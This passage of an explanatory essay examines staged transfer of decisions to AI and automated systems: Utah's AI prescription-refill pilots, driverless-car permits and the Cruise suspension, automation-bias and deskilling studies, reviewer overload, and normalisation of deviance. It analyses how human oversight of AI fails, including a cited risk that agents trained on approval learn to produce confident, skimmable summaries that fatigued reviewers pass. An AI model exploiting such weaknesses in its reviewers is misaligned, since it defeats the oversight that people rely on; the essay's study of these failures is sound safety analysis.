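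The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it moves to the next phase, including how often doctors agree with the program, but sets no pass mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

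The 97% figure is biased upward because a second opinion was sought only after an objection, so it could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also considered 31% of the program's refusals too cautious, and a co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, the reviewed cases would be evidence about an earlier version of the program.

Other Utah pilots have different terms. In one, the company Legion must reach fixed rates of agreement with doctors, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further than renewing prescriptions, with a program that chooses and prescribes acne treatments itself. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight creams, gels and similar treatments, but no pills.

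| Company | Doctors review before the pharmacy receives it | Doctors review afterwards | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | 5–10% a month |
| Legion | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |

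In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They complained that nobody had consulted them and argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) found that five AI specialists oversaw the programme, none of them a doctor. The state refused, and in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

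Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. In the last phase, however, officials might not learn about dangerous renewals that would justify ending it. Suppose the program authorised 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them were dangerous. A random 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time. Pharmacists and patients might still report problems, and Doctronic has to report any harm it learns of.

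About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. By November 2026, the state had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, HealthDay reports.

The dispute also changed how Utah sets up its pilots. Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees its reviews. August AI, which will also renew prescriptions, needs written permission to reduce human oversight. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's terms also include a list of drugs graded by risk, clearer liability provisions and an outside evaluation.

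### Taking the driver out of the car

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and deploying it for public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

During testing, companies must report collisions and how often a car stopped driving itself or the safety driver took over. To test without a driver, a company must certify that the car can operate safely in a defined area, keep a communication link to it, and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with it. The rules that took effect in 2018 set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate for this step. The department decides whether to accept the company's safety case.

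Arizona left more of the judgement to the companies. In October 2020, Waymo began offering rides without a supervisor on board to the general public near Phoenix. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reported 6.1 million miles with supervisors in the car but only 65,000 without them. Supervisors had prevented some crashes by taking over, so Waymo's researchers simulated what each car would have done if nobody had intervened. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts they counted, 29 happened only in simulation.

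This was a sensible way to estimate how the cars would drive alone, but it depended on the company's own assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. The much larger safety record that now supports Waymo came after it removed the supervisors.

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began to offer some rides without an employee in the car. Texas did not yet require a state permit for this, so Tesla decided for itself whether its evidence was sufficient. It had not published anything like Waymo's comparison with human drivers. In California, where Tesla held only the permit for testing with a driver, its ride service kept a person behind the wheel. Federal regulators can order a recall in either state, but they do not decide beforehand whether a company may remove the supervisor.

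### How California took authority back from Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, started with restricted authority. In June 2022 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to offer paid rides at any hour, although the city's fire chief had objected that the cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. Later that month a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet while the department investigated.

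On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had first shown them video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the full recording. A law firm hired by the company later found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video and that Cruise staff had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

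The suspension still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers, so California could withdraw the later permissions without banning the cars. But the department needed an accurate account of the crash to make that decision, and Cruise controlled much of the evidence. The suspension also caused the public relatively little disruption, because San Francisco still had buses, taxis and Waymo. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

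### What success at an early stage can show

Defenders of staging see it as ordinary safety engineering. Drug developers likewise start with a few dozen volunteers and move on to thousands of patients only if the early results are good. A small first stage limits how many people a bad system can harm, and it produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot.

Refusing to start also does harm. Doctronic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed, and attributed about 30% of the problem to trouble getting a prescription. He stands to gain from those figures, but some patients certainly go without drugs because they cannot reach a doctor. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could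 bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

Granting authority in stages need not end in full autonomy. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior software practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* and concluded that an AI system's authority should match the safeguards around it, and that more authority is not inherently better. A program could stay at full review for years and still be useful.

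Critics object that regulators choose easy cases for the early stages, so success there is weak evidence of how a program will handle the harder ones that follow. Suppose a program makes serious mistakes in 0.1% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones. A pilot limited to easy cases would show an error rate of 0.1%. If the program then took on every case, and one in 20 was hard, the rate would rise to about 0.35%, with most of the mistakes among the hard cases.

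The American College of Physicians argues that prescription renewals are often harder than they look, since a request may be the first sign that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe, but a good record with tablets would not show that it can manage injections. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver before the October crash, yet the car involved did not detect that a person was trapped underneath it.

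A regulator can meet part of this objection by returning to full review whenever the task changes. How the regulator counts cases also matters, even within one pilot. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that doctors would check the first 250 Doctronic prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement sets the total at 250 patients across all drugs. That averages little more than one patient for each of the about 190 drugs. Common medicines would account for most of the reviews, so the program could start renewing some of the rarer ones without prior approval before a doctor had checked any prescriptions for them.

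## Why human approval stops working as a check

Hospitals, companies and regulators that hand over authority in stages rely on a person to review the machine's decisions and stop the bad ones. That review can fail in four ways. Reviewers may trust the machine too much, see its mistakes too rarely to stay alert, lose the skill they need to recognise a mistake, or have too little time for each case. Each failure needs its own remedy. Training reviewers to be sceptical, for instance, does not give them more time when they have only 20 seconds per patient.

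### Trusting a machine that is wrong

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on misplaced trust in machines and distinguished automation bias from complacency. Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's bad advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Complacency leads people who are busy with other tasks to check an automated process too little, and to notice fewer of its faults than if they were doing the work by hand. They found both problems in experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

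In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how far radiologists would follow wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

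| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study had no condition without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column, which would make the gap between the columns larger than the harm done by the wrong ones.

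A later eye-tracking study suggests that some of these errors begin before the radiologist has formed an opinion. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the program wrongly indicated that nothing was there. They also looked less at those cases, which left them with less evidence of their own to check the program against.

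Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for weak, bulging arteries. When the AI program marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. However, each group contributed only 30 such readings.

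*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

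In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, with 423 people, they changed their answer in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot disagreed only half the time, and people almost never changed an answer it agreed with, so their accuracy over the whole mission fell by roughly half as much. They also reversed their decision about whether to kill in about two-thirds of disagreements.

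The participants were not soldiers, and the task did not resemble real targeting. They also had reason to defer to the robot. They rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. But they had no evidence that the robot was competent, and how readily they assumed it was should worry a hospital or an army.

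People judge machines better when they can see the results. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which participants learned after each decision whether they and the machine had been right. The participants trusted an accurate machine more than an inaccurate one. But a radiologist may wait a year to learn that a scan she cleared contained a cancer, or may never find out.

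Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and give good advice too little weight, as Agarwal's radiologists did. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both mistakes.

Whether people trust an algorithm too much or too little may depend on how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a military scenario, with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers more trusting before it makes them more careful. This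 is a guess, because the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

How readily people follow a machine's advice also depends on the kind of advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. They were describing their own behaviour, though, and may have done so too favourably. Still, someone who distrusts a computer's moral judgement can trust it completely to recognise a vehicle.

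### Warnings and redesigned screens

Holbrook's experiments already included two common remedies. The robot told participants it could be wrong, and they had to commit to an answer before hearing its opinion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this kind of commitment for people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Most participants gave way to the robot anyway. Because there was no comparison group, nobody can say whether the remedies made them give way less often.

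The machine's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid robot and in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Making software seem less human would therefore probably make staff only slightly more critical of it.

Warnings have worked better elsewhere. Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson reported in 2023 that people were better at finding cancers when the researchers presented the detection program as fallible. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance in a meal-planning task with "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying two of these on more serious decisions: a compulsory pause before the advice appears, and advice that appears only on request. But Mitchell and colleagues note that users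 may dislike such systems. A pause that is harmless in meal planning could also harm patients in an emergency department.

Dratsch proposed other changes in an interview with the Radiological Society of North America. Software could show the probability of each output, hospitals could teach staff how the system reasons, and managers could make sure that radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these. Agarwal's radiologists did see probabilities and still gave them the wrong weight, so displaying a number is probably not enough. Mitchell and colleagues argue that explanations can even backfire, since users rarely study them closely and may trust the machine more simply because it offers one.

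In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examined incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences. They recommend combining training, better design and better procedures. Case studies like these can show how a check failed, but not how many errors each remedy would prevent.

### Waiting for a mistake that rarely comes

Good machines create a different problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they don't know how to automate. The remaining operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is just as hard, because the operator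 has had little practice and the machine mostly fails in unusual conditions.

Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants and aircraft. She added that the operators of her day still had skills from running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may require the most spending on training. She based her argument on existing research rather than an experiment, and did not estimate the size of the effect.

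The effect of reliability on practice is easy to calculate. A reviewer who checks 100 decisions a day will see this many mistakes:

| Machine's error rate | Mistakes the reviewer can expect to meet |
|---|---|
| 4% | Four a day |
| 0.1% | One every ten working days |
| 0.01% | One every 100 working days |

A reviewer in the last row might approve several thousand correct decisions between one mistake and the next. The earlier calculation was based on reviewers catching the same share of errors however rare errors are. If approving so many correct decisions makes her miss more mistakes, human review stops being worthwhile sooner than calculated. If the reviewer in that example caught 10% of errors instead of 25%, the machine's error rate would have to be above 23%, not 10.7%, for her checks to reduce total errors. But boredom could also make her override fewer correct decisions, which would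 lower the threshold.

As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors into an AI agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Reviewers who miss too many would get a break, a different task or retraining. This gives reviewers practice and measures how often they catch errors, which a record of approvals cannot do. But a precise measurement needs many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A hospital would also have to make the planted cases realistic and ensure that none reached a patient.

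Employers could also track how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they disagree with the machine, though a reviewer can leave a file open for three minutes without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to game it.

### Losing the skill to check

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided because a machine usually does it. The medical evidence comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use programs that mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients whose doctors have high rates tend to be better protected against bowel cancer.

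Four Polish clinics introduced such a program in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the program arrived, and in 145 of 648 examinations without it (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

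The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. If the drop is real, they may have been searching less actively. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had become less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when a program marked growths for them. That would make the problem closer to complacency than to forgetting, and perhaps easier to reverse.

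The drop may also have other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many of the examinations studied. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

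If the effect is real, it also complicates the evidence for the program. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the program was introduced. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with the program and 22.4% without it. In trials that compare assisted and unassisted examinations by the same doctors, a program could therefore appear to help because it offsets a decline that it caused. However, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% may be due to chance.

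A Norwegian trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detection program, while they used one, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

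| Doctors | Before the program | With the program | Without the program, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using it on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after giving it up |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after giving it up |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But the uncertainty for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase.

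The two results may both be correct, because the Polish doctors were still using the program on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the program is gone. That would reassure a hospital that wants to stop using its program. It would be less reassuring if the program failed unexpectedly, because the doctors, like the Polish ones, would still have habits that depend on it.

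Other studies are also more encouraging than the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura's group in which detection without AI held up over three years, and an accompanying editorial called it *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the program. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with such a program did better colonoscopies afterwards, but the study included only six doctors. The evidence for deskilling is just as thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study.

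People can also learn a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants in a simulated diagnosis task worked with a biased program and kept making the same error after the researchers took the program away. Their error rate did not fall as they continued alone, so they were not just taking time to readjust. Someone who has learned a machine's errors is less likely to notice them when checking its decisions.

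Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), responding to the Polish study in a letter with the same title, describe the loss of unaided skill as "skill reallocation". A doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths, they argue, can put more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do next. They compare the change to the arrival of calculators and autopilots, and say it becomes dangerous only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the machine is absent or misleading. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

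Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the program switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The risk to patients depends on who is practising. In Norway, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the program than without it, so their patients would probably lose little. The inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the program and 31.9% before they had it, so some of their patients might leave with a polyp that the program would have marked. Practising on simulators would avoid that risk, but nobody has yet shown that either kind of practice preserves doctors' ability to catch a program's mistakes.

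### Too many cases for each reviewer

A skilled and sceptical reviewer still needs time. If a team shares its cases equally and does nothing else, the time available is

seconds per case = reviewers × hours × 3,600 / cases

Ten reviewers who share 1,440 cases over an eight-hour day have 200 seconds for each case. If the machine starts producing 14,400 cases a day, they have 20 seconds. This can happen without any change to the rules. A human still approves every case, and the organisation can still truthfully say that a person reviews every decision. To keep the original 200 seconds, it would need 100 reviewers. In practice, reviewers would have even less time for most cases, because this calculation leaves out breaks, paperwork and the extra time that difficult cases take.

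*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) builds a general argument on this arithmetic. It concerns software companies where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and an engineer approves it. G is the rate at which decisions arrive, and H is the rate at which a person can properly check them. While G is no greater than H, the engineer can understand what she approves. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, she can only glance at the test results and sign. The result is a "responsibility vacuum", in which decisions take effect although nobody has both the authority to make them and the capacity to understand them. In the example above, if a proper check takes 200 seconds, H is 1,440 cases a day and G is ten times as large.

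Romanchuk and Bondar argue for this claim but offer no measurements to support it. Their code examples are schematic, and they say the argument does not depend on the value of τ. A fixed number of people cannot carefully check an unlimited number of decisions. But their claim that review collapses suddenly at a threshold, instead of getting gradually worse, is more doubtful. A reviewer with 100 seconds may catch most of what she would have caught in 200, and only an experiment that varied the time could show where her performance breaks down.

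They also claim that adding automated tests widens the gap, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. This is plausible given what experiments show about automation bias, but again they offer no data. If the claim is true, engineers would understand less of what they sign, but the product might still become safer, because tests can catch faults that a hurried engineer would miss.

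Romanchuk and Bondar argue that under a heavy enough workload, relying on a machine's signals is the only way to do the job. An engineer, a radiologist or an officer approving military targets may know exactly what a proper check requires and have no time to do it. This changes how we should judge the reviewer, because psychologists usually treat such reliance as a bias that a more careful person could resist.

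Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper has no new data, and the evidence it cites varies in strength. It draws on experiments on automation bias, research into how experienced developers supervise coding agents, and developers' own reports of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Its evidence for loss of ability over time comes mainly from studies of other kinds of AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It cites no study that follows the same supervisors of agents for months and tests whether they get worse at catching errors.

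The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so if tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, later systems may produce more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not as something anyone has observed in a deployed agent.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for an organisation whose reviewers cannot keep up. It can slow the machine enough for people to check its decisions. It can make someone responsible for batches of decisions, or for the system, instead of for each decision. Or it can let the machine decide and accept liability as an organisation. They think better tests and training only postpone the choice.

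Reviewers could also save time by checking only the hardest tenth of cases, as in the earlier example. With that program's error rates, the 1,440 hardest of 14,400 cases would contain about 360 of the 580 errors, and the ten reviewers could spend 200 seconds on each case. This works only if the program can identify the hard cases, and it would still leave 220 errors among the 12,960 decisions that no person had looked at.

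## How small steps add up to a large transfer

A hospital that cannot review every decision may sensibly give a program the ordinary cases and keep its doctors for the unusual ones. Later steps can look just as sensible and still lead to an arrangement that nobody would have chosen at the start. A numerical example shows how this can happen without any careless decision.

### A baseline that moves

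Suppose 95% of a hospital's cases are ordinary. Doctors err in 6% of ordinary cases and 20% of unusual ones, while a program errs in 4% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones. The hospital can tell the two kinds apart, so it gives the program only the ordinary cases, and the overall error rate falls from 6.7% to 4.8%.

The doctors now see only one case in 20. They get out of practice, and their error rate on unusual cases rises to 45%. Meanwhile, the developer reduces the program's error rate on those cases to 40%. The hospital compares the two rates and hands over the unusual cases too.

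| Arrangement | Errors in 9,500 ordinary cases | Errors in 500 unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide everything | 570 | 100 | 670 (6.7%) |
| Program takes ordinary cases, doctors still in practice | 380 | 100 | 480 (4.8%) |
| Program takes ordinary cases, doctors out of practice | 380 | 225 | 605 (6.05%) |
| Improved program decides everything | 380 | 200 | 580 (5.8%) |

Both handovers reduced errors when the hospital made them, and the final arrangement is better than the original one. But it produces 100 more errors than the hospital would have had if its doctors had stayed in practice. The hospital gave the program the unusual cases mainly because the doctors had become worse at them. If they had stayed in practice, the program would have needed an error rate below 20% to outperform them. Nobody decided on the rise from 480 errors to 605, so no committee met to consider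 whether it was acceptable.

Suppose that, to stay in practice, the doctors must go on handling a fifth of the ordinary cases, where they err more often than the program. That adds 38 errors, for a total of 518, still well below 580. The doctors could take about half of the ordinary cases before the total reached 580.

The outcome depends on how much skill the doctors lose, and the evidence that they lose any is limited. If their error rate on unusual cases had risen only to 35%, they would still have made fewer errors than the improved program. If the program's error rate had fallen to 15%, giving it the unusual cases would have been justified even when compared with doctors in full practice.

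### How people get used to warning signs

The hospital's managers could have noticed that the doctors were making more mistakes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how capable people can come to treat repeated warnings like this as normal. She examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The danger came from O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between segments of the booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, the US space agency, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

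Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Instead she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had consistently followed it. Engineers could not observe the seals in flight, so they examined the boosters afterwards, fixed what had gone wrong and flew again. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the seals as an acceptable risk. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan as writing that engineers and managers "together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

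The shuttle's 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time.

A human check can weaken in the same way. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to open every scan before signing the program's report. On a busy night a doctor signs some reports without opening the scans, and no patient comes to harm. If the program rarely makes a serious mistake, the first few hundred reports signed this way may well contain none. Colleagues start skipping the scans too, and eventually the hospital changes the procedure to match, so an inspector who arrives later will find everyone following the rules.

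Information can also fail to reach the people who need it. According to a 2005 summary of Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, by PSNet, an American patient-safety website, knowledge at NASA was scattered among groups that tended towards secrecy, and staff minimised or explained away unwelcome test results. In a hospital, radiologists may know which checks they skip and the software team may know what the program misses, while managers see only the average error rate.

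Vaughan chose her case because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often people accept an irregularity and turn out to be right. NASA repeated the pattern in 2003, when a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. Vaughan served on the investigation board, whose report echoed the findings about Challenger. The second accident makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, although both happened at the same agency.

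### When practice comes before debate

Whole countries can also get used to a new way of doing things. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) examines how this happens with weapons, defining a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour. Fundamental norms, such as human rights, concern what is morally right, while procedural norms, such as efficiency or obedience to orders, concern what works in an organisation.

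Bode and Huelss argue that practice can create a fundamental norm before any parliament or UN conference has discussed it. Engineers and soldiers develop, test and use a weapon in a certain way, the routine spreads, and people come to see it as the right way to act. Researchers usually assume the opposite order, in which states first debate a norm and then write procedures to carry it out.

The phrase "human control" leaves open whether an operator must study each target or whether a few seconds to press a stop button is enough. If armed forces have worked with a stop button for years, diplomats may come to accept that as human control. Bode and Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* that air-defence systems have already shifted the standard in small steps. Bode (2023) adds in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* that the public debate still treats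 autonomous weapons as a future problem.

Their 2018 article, which relies mainly on American drone strikes, argues that the strikes set precedents for killing suspected terrorists abroad but did not create new customary law. Customary law would require consistent practice by many states and a belief that the law allows or demands it. The article cites a 2013 poll in which 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets considered a threat to the United States. But the poll does not show that the use of drones caused the approval. Voters may have liked a weapon that kept American soldiers out of danger.

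Using a weapon can also lead to a ban on it. Bode and Huelss themselves note that states comprehensively regulated chemical weapons only after armies had used them. Debate about autonomous weapons has also had some effect. Bode (2025) writes that several international initiatives now recognise the need for sufficient human control over the use of force. How much control is sufficient remains open, and established practice is likely to have the most influence on the answer.

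### Rivals and emergencies

Competition can make it costly to keep people in practice. Suppose one hospital group has its doctors handle a fifth of the ordinary cases, while a rival gives all of its ordinary cases to the program. The first group's error rate is 5.18%, and the rival's is 4.8% until its doctors' skills fade. The rival probably also spends less on staff. If insurers choose between the two on this year's figures, the first group loses business because it kept its doctors in practice for later years.

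This pressure is stronger for armies. A weapon that must consult an operator and wait for an answer is slower than one that acts alone, and an enemy can jam the connection. Bode and Huelss expect that once one army adopts autonomous weapons for these reasons, others will feel pressure to follow. They also describe pressure against adoption, since military organisations are built around control and are reluctant to give it up. The American military has cancelled several programmes after investing heavily in them. Companies also have reason to be cautious, as Cruise found when it lost its permits.

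Emergencies can bring about changes that nobody would have approved in normal times. Bode and Huelss (2017) give the example of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which weakened the rule, agreed on by states, that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken this rule, but did not base his sentence on the violation, partly because the US Navy had fought the same way in the Pacific. The rule remained law but had become much harder to enforce.

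The war in Ukraine may be producing another exception. Loitering munitions are weapons that circle over an area until they find a target. An operator usually approves the attack, but Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that the Ukrainian army uses some that strike without human approval in the final stage. Whether armies will keep doing this in peacetime is unknown.

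An emergency exception tends to last when it continues until someone decides to end it. By the time the emergency is over, staff have learned the new routine and suppliers depend on the orders. With an expiry date, the people who want to keep the exception have to make a case for it.

### Why it is hard to go back

Suppose the hospital in the example realises that it would do better with doctors who are well practised. If it returns the unusual cases to its out-of-practice doctors at once, errors rise from 580 to 605. If the doctors also take a fifth of the ordinary cases to regain their skill, errors rise to 643 while they retrain, which is 63 more than before. Afterwards, the hospital would have 62 fewer errors than before.

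If the hospital sees 10,000 cases a year and retraining takes one year, it needs about another year to make up for the additional errors. From then on, its total number of errors stays lower than it would have been without retraining. But a manager whose performance is judged annually has little reason to start, and it is hard to tell this year's patients that they must accept more mistakes for the sake of later patients.

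Retraining also requires having doctors to retrain, and the hospital may have let experienced ones go or stopped hiring beginners. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills. New doctors would then need full training, which takes much longer than a refresher.

Eventually the hospital may lose its evidence that the better arrangement was possible. The 20% error rate would appear only in old records, from different patients and perhaps older scanners. Anyone who proposed going back could point only to today's doctors, who err in 45% of unusual cases. Keeping a small group of doctors in practice would preserve their skill and provide a current error rate for comparison.

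This kind of lock-in does less harm if the machine has become better than people ever were. Even then, the hospital needs a way to treat patients when the program fails.

### What a slippery-slope argument has to show

Someone who foresees all this might oppose the first step, arguing that a program trusted with ordinary cases will end up deciding everything. This slippery-slope argument is so far only a prediction. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh set out how to test such predictions in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), which defines a slippery slope as a situation in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that others will choose B, which you oppose. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* also stresses that the first step makes the next more likely but not inevitable.

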